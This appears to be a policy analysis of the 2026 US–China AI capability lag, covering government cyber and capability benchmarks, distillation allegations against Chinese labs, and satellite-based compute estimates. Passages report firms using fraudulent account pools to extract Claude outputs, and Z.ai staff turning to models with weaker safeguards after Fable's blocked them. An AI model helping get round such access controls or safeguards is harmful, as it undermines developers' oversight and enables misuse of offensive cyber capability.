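CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win. NIST quoted Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, as saying that "American AI dominates" when it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models. Readers could reasonably suspect CAISI of picking tests on which DeepSeek would do badly, but CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. V4 also trailed older American models in the British government's tests, which cover only cyber skills, though by less on some tasks.

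Outsiders cannot check whether PortBench is fair because its tasks are private. If CAISI published them, developers could train on them, and the benchmark would lose most of its value. An agency could partly address this by asking a trusted laboratory in another country to audit the tasks.

The weighting is harder to defend. The five domains had equal weight, but cyber and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each in the V4 test, so those two of the nine benchmarks carried two-fifths of the weight. V4 was furthest behind on those two and PortBench, which together carried half. scaling01 objects to hand-picked weights in a different index, and the same objection applies here. Equal weights are simple and hard to manipulate after the fact, but nobody has shown that they reflect what matters to national power. Reporting a separate lag for each domain would make the result depend less on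 the weights. CAISI also had only partial results for V4 on the hacking puzzles and estimated the score from those.

The test set-up can also lower a model's score. CAISI gave all the models the same basic agent software and the same budgets, which makes the comparison fair but may not show each model's best performance. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings to limit this problem. In a later test of a Z.ai model, using the developer's own prompt raised maths scores by 5 to 10 per cent.

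Cloutier and colleagues think it is a mistake to measure all historical models with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its era. CAISI's statistical method can link old tests to new ones, but it assumes that every test measures the same underlying ability. V4's uneven results suggest that this assumption is only roughly true.

On balance, CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is more useful to an intelligence agency than DeepSeek's estimate of two months, because an agency cares about tasks that nobody can practise for. However, the agency should treat eight months as an estimate for the mix of skills CAISI tested.

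### GLM-5.2 and the cyber gap

Two months later, the lag seemed to have shrunk. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the open-weight model, which Z.ai released in June, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber skills, it found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months.

Much of the improvement may come from a change in the tests. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were both tested on eight of the benchmarks, and on seven their scores were within about two percentage points of each other. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only on the hacking puzzles, with 39 per cent to V4's 32. Yet CAISI compared V4 to GPT-5, and GLM-5.2 to a model four months newer. The later assessment had no abstract reasoning domain, so it left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly, and it added a cyber benchmark. An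 analyst who charted the fall from eight months to six without allowing for these changes would probably overstate how fast China was catching up.

The British results come from a more consistent series. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a gap of four to eight months for AI in general, using other organisations' data.

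The range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. UK AISI also tested models in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but in the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

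Followers thus seem to learn separate skills sooner than they learn to combine them in a long operation. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests, and it thinks its set-up slightly underestimates the open-weight models.

The followers were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run in the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

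These readings differ partly because each uses its own follower, tests and definition of a match.

| Measured by | Follower | What counted as a match | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model on each day since 2023 | A score within one point | Many benchmarks on one scale | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model on each day, January to May 2026 | Better in at least 5% of resamples | Many benchmarks on one scale | 4 months; 6 with a stricter rule |
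| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | A similar combined score | Nine benchmarks in five domains | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | A similar combined score | Nine benchmarks in four domains | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar success at the same tasks | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |

These differences explain some of the apparent conflict between the estimates. Under a strict definition of a match, the leading followers were roughly six to eight months behind across a broad range of skills in the first half of 2026. Shorter estimates come from looser definitions, narrow cyber tasks or tests that the developers chose.

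### Kimi K3 and two kinds of ranking

Kimi K3's release in July showed how much public rankings and government tests can differ. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding, which covers the visible parts of websites. K3 also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking, and it cost 40 per cent less. It ranked third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. scaling01 calculated that this put it about a month and a half behind the American frontier.

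Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent. None tested cyber skills, biology or chemistry, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics among them. When Epoch AI tested K3 on the very hard problems of FrontierMath, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

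A week after the announcement, the British and American governments published their own results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on ExploitBench, where it had to attack 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The benchmark gives partial credit for each stage of an attack. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. K3 did not achieve this on any of the flaws, while the best American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 on average.

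K3 succeeded in none of its 41 attempts. If the attempts were independent, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, but a rate near the American models' 49 per cent would be inconsistent with the result. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, with partial credit, K3 scored 32 per cent and the leading American models 76. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned from Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests.

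The gap was narrower in the simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times. An agency would need to decide in advance whether matching a capability means succeeding once or succeeding reliably. One success may be enough for a criminal who can try many times, but a military planner would want most attempts to work.

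The assessment was preliminary and covered a few tests. All 41 flaws were in the same piece of software, and the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the public could not have got the same results from those models. The assessment still contradicted the idea that America's lead had gone. K3 had nearly caught up on popular coding and office tasks but was well behind on a dangerous skill that its developer had not advertised.

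### Whether anyone has matched Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the best recent test of how long a lead lasts. It and GPT-5.5 made one of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen. In July, the institute warned that it could not use its estimated lag of four to seven months to predict whether open-weight models would match that jump, because the ones it had tested had matched only older models.

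In July, the followers were still far behind. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on the private software test PortBench, while Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent. On the hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored 39 and Mythos Preview scored 66.

Forecasters expected Chinese models to take until winter or later to match Mythos Preview. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161 and extended the trend in Chinese scores to project when they would reach that level. The projected date was March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. Moonshot's own trend was steeper and would reach that level in late December 2026. The head of Z.ai told Elon Musk that a GLM model would be in the same class as Mythos before the first quarter of 2027, according to the original headline of Udinmwen (2026), in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*.

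Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, reported that it came fourth on Artificial Analysis's index, three points behind the best American model. The case of K3 shows why this ranking alone could not establish a match.

Better evidence came in December, when UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old one. The institute treats Mythos 5 as the closed frontier as of June. K3.1 Pro was therefore about four months behind when it was released, and about five when Moonshot published its weights in November.

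*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. With so few attempts, either model could be much better than the other. Three successes in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The networks also had no human defenders.

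This comparison did not include Mythos Preview. But Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview, and unless it was worse at this kind of attack, a follower had matched Mythos Preview at it after about six months. There is no equivalent evidence for Mythos Preview's other abilities. A strong result in simulated networks does not show that K3.1 Pro can find and exploit flaws in a modern browser as well as Mythos Preview can, or that it would match Mythos Preview's PortBench score. An agency should record a probable match in autonomous network attacks and leave open whether K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview more broadly until someone runs it on the same private tests.

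The six-month gap is much shorter than the year or more that would be strong evidence against easy copying. UK AISI judges that the gap has "broadly held" since July, so open-weight models have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into Zero Energy, the hardest of the three networks, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both broken into it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

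## Why followers catch up

A follower that stays within six months of the leader by training on its outputs will probably fall further behind if it loses access to them, unlike one that keeps up through its own skill. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, is close to fully dependent on other developers. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, its Fugu Ultra system switches between other developers' public models, and Sakana claims this gives it performance at the level of Anthropic's Mythos. If those developers stopped serving Sakana, Fugu Ultra would lose much of that performance the same day.

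Suppose the leader and a follower both gain 14 points a year on the ECI, and the follower is 7 points, or six months, behind. If 6 of the follower's 14 points depend on access to the leader's outputs, losing that access cuts its pace to 8 points a year. A year later it is 13 points behind, a lag of about 11 months. A follower that started with the same six-month lag but didn't depend on the outputs would still be six months behind.

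The reason followers catch up also affects how officials judge existing policies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) argued that people who overlook copying will mistake rapid Chinese progress for proof that American chip controls have failed. Anthropic has a stake in this argument because it has long supported the controls, but the logic is sound.

### Four routes and the traces they leave

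A developer that distils a rival's model gains more if the answers include the reasoning, because its own model, the student, can then learn the steps as well as the result. The rival's model can also invent practice problems and grade the student's attempts. Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that developers now commonly use distillation to create synthetic training data. This is often legitimate, as when they make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

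| Route | What the follower gets | Traces it may leave | What would interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's outputs | Answers, reasoning and grades to train on | Repetitive requests from many linked accounts; weakness at whatever the rival's model refuses to do | Closing access at every supplier at once |
| Stolen weights | The whole model | Signs of a break-in or a disloyal employee; a sudden match on every test, including private ones | Better security, but only before the theft |
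| Published methods and moving staff | Knowledge of how to train a model | Papers and hiring records; several followers improving soon after one publication or departure | Secrecy and restrictions on hiring |
| Independent invention | Methods of its own | New techniques that rivals adopt; strength where the leader is weak | Little, apart from limits on chips |

The routes overlap. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities into its own model, others can freely distil from that model. A company could therefore depend on Claude without ever querying it, and Anthropic's logs would contain no record of the company.

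Some traces are also easy to misread. Moonshot's Kimi has reportedly introduced itself as Claude, which looks like a sign of distillation. A writer for China-US Focus quotes Claude's explanation that the user had probably misconfigured something or prompted Kimi to say it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own. If so, a reply in which Kimi calls itself Claude might actually have come from Claude.

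An agency that measured the lag by testing Kimi or DeepSeek through its developer's own service could end up testing Claude and conclude that the lag had vanished. It should download the weights and run them on its own computers.

### The distillation allegations

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this and generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, in a letter to two senators that Reuters saw and The Standard reported. These add up to the totals usually cited, at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, but Anthropic's September figures are much larger.

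| Developer | February and June disclosures | September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | 151 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

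Adding the columns would count some of Alibaba's exchanges twice because the periods overlap. The figures also mix different activities. Most of the exchanges Anthropic attributes to Z.ai were used to clean up material Z.ai had already extracted. Nearly 300,000 of Moonshot's requests were the forwarded customer requests, sent over ten days, and Moonshot kept at least some of the replies for training.

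The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much ability was copied. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so distillation on this scale could plausibly have helped a great deal. But Anthropic has not published an estimate of how many points or months any Chinese model gained.

When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It evidently thought the newest outputs were worth having.

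#### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check these claims, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Evidence from China is harder to dismiss as commercial rivalry. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and finds that some of the research aims to acquire Western models' reasoning abilities.

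In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling U.S. AI models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns but did not allege that it directed them, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

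The advisory carries more weight than a company's blog post because the agencies may have sources that Anthropic lacks. But Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as heavy backers of the investigation, so the advisory may rely on some of the same evidence as the blog post.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. China's Ministry of Commerce issued the fullest denial. According to CSET's introduction to its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry flatly rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

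The ministry has a point that distillation is common. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, defending distillation as an essential technique and asking policymakers not to confuse it with taking data without authorisation. Caixin's report also quotes a Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance, who thinks American companies lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

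#### Fifteen days in July

The most specific dispute was over Moonshot's Kimi K3. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his sarcastic conclusion that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS".

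Xian's dates leave out early June, when Fable 5 was available, before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it and Anthropic shut it off for everyone. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* puts the restriction two days after Anthropic's letter of 10 June. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable for a few days in June as well as two weeks in July.

That is still far too short to train a frontier model from scratch, but the advisory accuses Moonshot of using Fable's outputs for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which come late in training. A few weeks could be enough for some of that work.

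The evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is fairly strong, but the public evidence that K3 gained much from Fable in particular is weak. Anthropic's September account gives the Fable claim surprisingly little support. In that account, Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older and weaker line of Claude models, and the only attempt it describes that targeted Fable was by Z.ai.

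#### Two reports from Washington

On 20 November, two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models and where those models came from. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), available in full from the House Homeland Security Committee, found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

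The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding tool, about their use of Chinese models. These companies could explain why they chose the models but would have had little way of knowing how the developers trained them. The investigation's account of distillation draws on agency advisories, classified briefings and talks with frontier developers, so the public version of the report adds little independent evidence, though the classified annex may contain more.

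In October, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, published a report on the same subject. Its online companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, repeats Anthropic's total of 44.8 million exchanges but calls the figures allegations that nobody has independently verified. It also warns that benchmark data alone cannot separate China's own progress from gains from distillation.

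In SCSP's chart, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the ECI shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies say the distillation campaigns have run since at least late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before the period they describe, and the gap widened during it. Distillation may still have mattered, because American progress sped up around the same time with the arrival of reasoning models, and the gap might have grown further without distillation.

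### Evidence of original engineering

China has many capable researchers of its own. In testimony to the Select Committee in April, Kyle Chan called the distillation campaigns serious but said they did not fully explain Chinese progress. He argued that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese laboratories have published innovations that American researchers recognise. In 2022, as many as half of the researchers represented at top AI conferences such as NeurIPS were Chinese.

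In February 2024, for example, months before the campaigns that the agencies describe, DeepSeek published a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. This saves compute because training doesn't need a second model to estimate how well each attempt should have gone. DeepSeek later used the method to train R1. It could not have learned the method from a rival's answers, because answers do not record how a developer trained the model that wrote them.

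DeepSeek also adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, which it could not have done by copying Claude's answers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* calls this adaptation V4's most novel feature. The Council still thinks DeepSeek depends heavily on American technology, partly because US officials assert that it trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips.

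However, a follower's original engineering can also depend on access to the leader's models. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and advance its research on model design. If this is right, Alibaba was using Claude for research help as well as for training data. Alibaba would keep the resulting methods if it lost access to Claude, but it might develop new ones more slowly.

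### Tests that could separate the causes

Weak results on held-out tests can be a sign of distillation, but they have other possible explanations. A model that has only imitated answers to familiar questions should do worse on unfamiliar ones, and in April the White House argued that distilled models match the originals on selected benchmarks but not in full. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit that description, since the model was much weaker on private tests than on well-known ones. The same gap could appear if the developer had trained the model heavily on public tests without copying anyone, or had too little compute to train it for long tasks.

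Skill on unfamiliar problems does not rule out distillation, because a student model that learns its teacher's reasoning can apply it to new problems. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) thinks the White House's claim had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, and cites the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

#### Skills that the leader blocks

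A more specific test is whether a follower does worse at skills the leader's public model refuses to demonstrate than at skills it will demonstrate. The Decoder reasoned this way when it linked Kimi K3's failure at browser attacks to the requests Anthropic blocks.

Attacking browsers is also difficult, and Moonshot may have given it a low priority. A fair test would compare K3 with a developer that trails the frontier but does not distil. Suppose K3 were nine months behind on browser attacks and four on coding, while an American company that had never trained on Claude's outputs was eight months behind on browser attacks and four on coding. The blocked requests could then explain only about one of the five extra months by which K3 trails on browser attacks.

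Anthropic's own research also undermines the test. Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can bring a follower closer to dangerous cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about cyber attacks. If reasoning carries over in this way, a distilled model will not necessarily be weak at the skills the leader blocks.

Another difficulty is that a follower blocked by one model's safeguards can turn to other models. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to extract Fable's cyber skills and gave up because the safeguards got in the way. Its employees then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, so Z.ai seems to have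 acquired the skill despite Fable's safeguards.

#### Marked answers

In the September advisory, the agencies recommend that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. Companies could also use this countermeasure to test for distillation. If a company gave the suspected accounts answers with a harmless, unusual pattern that it used nowhere else, and the same pattern appeared in a follower's next model, the company would have good evidence that the follower had trained on those answers.

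It would still not know how much the follower had gained. Another drawback, The Next Web observes, is that any ordinary customer the company wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A harmless mark would reduce that harm, but a mark subtle enough to escape a distiller's notice might also disappear when the distiller cleaned its data.

#### Withheld models and closed accounts

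When a company withholds a model, followers cannot learn from its outputs. If they match it as quickly as they match released models, they did not need those outputs. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 to the general public and says it has seen no attempt to distil either. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulated networks after about four months. The report about Z.ai's exploits implies a five-month lag behind Mythos Preview.

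These are the best public results on the question, and they suggest that withholding a single model does not secure a long lead. They do not show that the followers caught up without help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in cyber skills to Mythos Preview, went on sale in April, and the advisory accuses Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of the year. Followers may have learned from these models what they could not learn from Mythos. Anthropic also sees only its own traffic, so it might have missed stolen weights or transcripts leaked by an approved user.

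The June shutdown of Fable 5 is weak evidence of how much followers depend on the model, even though it cut off everyone on a known date. It lasted about 19 days, so even a follower that depended on Fable completely would have lost only that much time, and differences in release timing alone can change a measured lag by more. Followers could also keep training on answers they had already stored, and other American models remained available.

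Bans on individual accounts have been even less conclusive, because the followers found replacements. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. An analyst who saw no change in Alibaba's progress after the ban could not conclude that Alibaba had no use for Claude, since it had never really lost access. Companies can also get Claude's answers without an account. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

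A convincing test would need all the leading American companies to cut off access at the same time and confirm that the traffic had stopped. Even then, an agency should not expect a clear result for at least a year. In the example of a follower that slows from 14 points a year to 8, the gap widens by only 3 points in the first six months, which a single strong or weak release could hide. Stored answers could delay the effect further.

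## Chips, data centres and spending as early signals

A developer must buy, house and power chips before it can train a frontier model, so an agency that watches these inputs can learn of a large training effort long before there is a model to test. Land clearing for a Huawei data centre campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, began in October 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The first AI building started operating in June 2025, and two more followed in May and August 2026. Buildings there took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to full operation.

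Long lead times also let an analyst rule out some growth in capacity. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to open at Horinger in late December 2026. Only one other was under construction in August, and it will probably not be ready until February 2028. Whatever Beijing decides now, the site should gain almost no capacity during 2027 unless Huawei replaces the chips in its existing buildings.

Inputs are weaker evidence of what a developer intends, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

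### What outsiders can see

| Signal | When it appears | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of building sites | One to two years before the chips run | A finished building may be empty or hold ordinary servers |
| Power connections | Often before construction ends | A site can have power to spare and few chips |
| Customs and procurement records | Months before installation | Smuggled chips are missing, and so are chips rented abroad |
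| Export licence applications | Before chips are shipped | Smugglers do not apply |
| Company accounts and share prospectuses | Mostly after the money is spent | They may not separate training from serving customers |
| Prices for renting chips | Within weeks of a change in demand | Prices also fall when newer chips arrive |

Agencies can read some records that outsiders cannot. For example, a US rule of January 2026, published in the Federal Register, requires certain applicants for chip export licences to list their remote users in China and seven other places.

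Comparing countries by private investment would understate China's effort, perhaps badly. Tallies of private investment mostly count money that investors put into companies, so they miss state money and what Huawei spends out of its own revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the operating part of Horinger alone cost $6.4 billion, and *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) describes the wider Chinese expansion as government-led.

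### From cooling towers to chips

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) calculated from rooftop cooling equipment that the computers in four finished buildings on the campus could draw a total of 286 megawatts. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone have very few cooling towers. Cottier and Bye left that zone out because modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, and need cooling to match. For the four finished buildings in the other zones, they used the type, size and number of cooling units to work out how much heat each building could shed, and from that how much power its computers could draw.

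They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had coloured ghosts, which indicate movement. Three of the four buildings were in use.

Epoch AI also allows for empty racks. Operators in the Horinger area reportedly fill about 76 per cent of their racks. This reduces the 286 megawatts to about 217, of which 170 are in the three working buildings.

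No satellite can photograph the chips inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. To compare them with American chips, they converted them into H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, this unit is a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. A 910C is worth about 0.76:

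105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

Including the older chips, the total came to 81,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity.

The 90 per cent range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. An agency should not rely on the 7 per cent figure, but even at the top of the range Horinger would have only about an eighth of the American site's computing capacity. The estimate would also mean that Horinger had used about 11 per cent of the 910C chips available, which is plausible for one of China's largest sites. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

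The Chinese chips probably perform worse in practice than their peak speed suggests. Epoch AI has described their software as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expected Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips whenever they could get them.

Electricity is an even worse guide to China's computing capacity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's huge expansion of power generation as its edge over the United States, but China lacks chips. Epoch AI projects that Horinger's power will rise by 63 per cent between December 2026 and early 2028, while its computing capacity will rise by only 36 per cent.

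### Compute that the pictures miss

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, possibly in very large numbers. In October 2026, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is 12 times Horinger's capacity and exceeds the combined capacity of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March, which was about 690,000 H100-equivalents.

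Nobody outside the industry can check the figure. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, researchers have a reasonable idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but cloud providers do not publish how much computing they rent to Chinese customers. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reported in July that Michael Kratsios had suggested Moonshot got round the chip controls. It also reported that the Commerce Department was investigating Chinese companies, including Moonshot.

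Smuggling has limits as a way to catch up, though. Huawei's own chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have as much memory as Nvidia but only a ninth of the computing power.

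Even a perfect count of chips would not tell an analyst how good the models are. If capability depended on compute alone, the follower's lag in years would be:

lag = ln(compute gap) / ln(yearly growth in the leader's compute)

Tao cites estimates that the United States has about five times as much AI compute as China, and up to ten times as much in high-performance clusters. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so a fivefold gap should produce a lag of about 12 months and a tenfold gap one of about 17. This calculation is crude, because it assumes that the largest training run takes the same share of each country's chips. In early 2026 the leading Chinese models were only six to eight months behind. Better methods, distillation or a larger share of chips devoted to training could each explain the shorter lag.

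RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models during 2025 despite this shortage of chips. That overestimated China's pace, but RAND was right that models could be close in capability while chip stocks were far apart. RAND expected the American advantage in compute to matter more for spreading AI through the economy.

### Racing for the frontier, or for something else

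Some of the companies' plans look like a race. DeepSeek intends to build a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Moonshot was considering a $5 billion share listing in Hong Kong in September, and *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) notes that export controls had restricted chips but not capital. At the November rental price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300, $5 billion would rent about 79,000 of those chips for a year, which together would have well over twice Horinger's capacity.

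Epoch AI expects Horinger's next building, which will use the same type of chip, to supply the equivalent of 37,000 H100s from 135 megawatts. At that ratio, a gigawatt would supply the equivalent of about 270,000, a quarter of what Colossus 2 has now.

The opposing view is that Chinese developers compete mainly on cost, openness and widespread use. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus. DeepSeek's prices are good evidence for this view. Fortune (2026) reported that V4-Pro would cost $3.48 per million output tokens, against $30 from OpenAI and $25 from Anthropic, and that DeepSeek expected to cut the price further as Huawei made more chips. A company that put reaching the frontier first would presumably use those extra chips for training.

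The official build-out also looks too slow for a race. Tao cites a projection that China's AI compute will grow from 1,037 exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second) at the end of 2025 to 2,782 by 2028. This is about 39 per cent a year, while the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to sixfold a year. China could keep up only briefly by giving its largest training runs a bigger share of the total. But the projection is a year old, and if it counts only computers inside China, it leaves out those rented abroad.

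#### Constraint or choice

Low spending on frontier training may mean that a country does not want to race, or that it cannot buy the chips. China does have a chip shortage. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded supply. In eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), industry figures cite the compute gap as a reason for caution. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) states that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

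A shortage of chips can also make laboratories more efficient, which may look like a deliberate strategy. One commentator told the German broadcaster DW that the chip controls had forced Chinese laboratories to be more creative and efficient. If so, they might return to expensive training once they had the chips.

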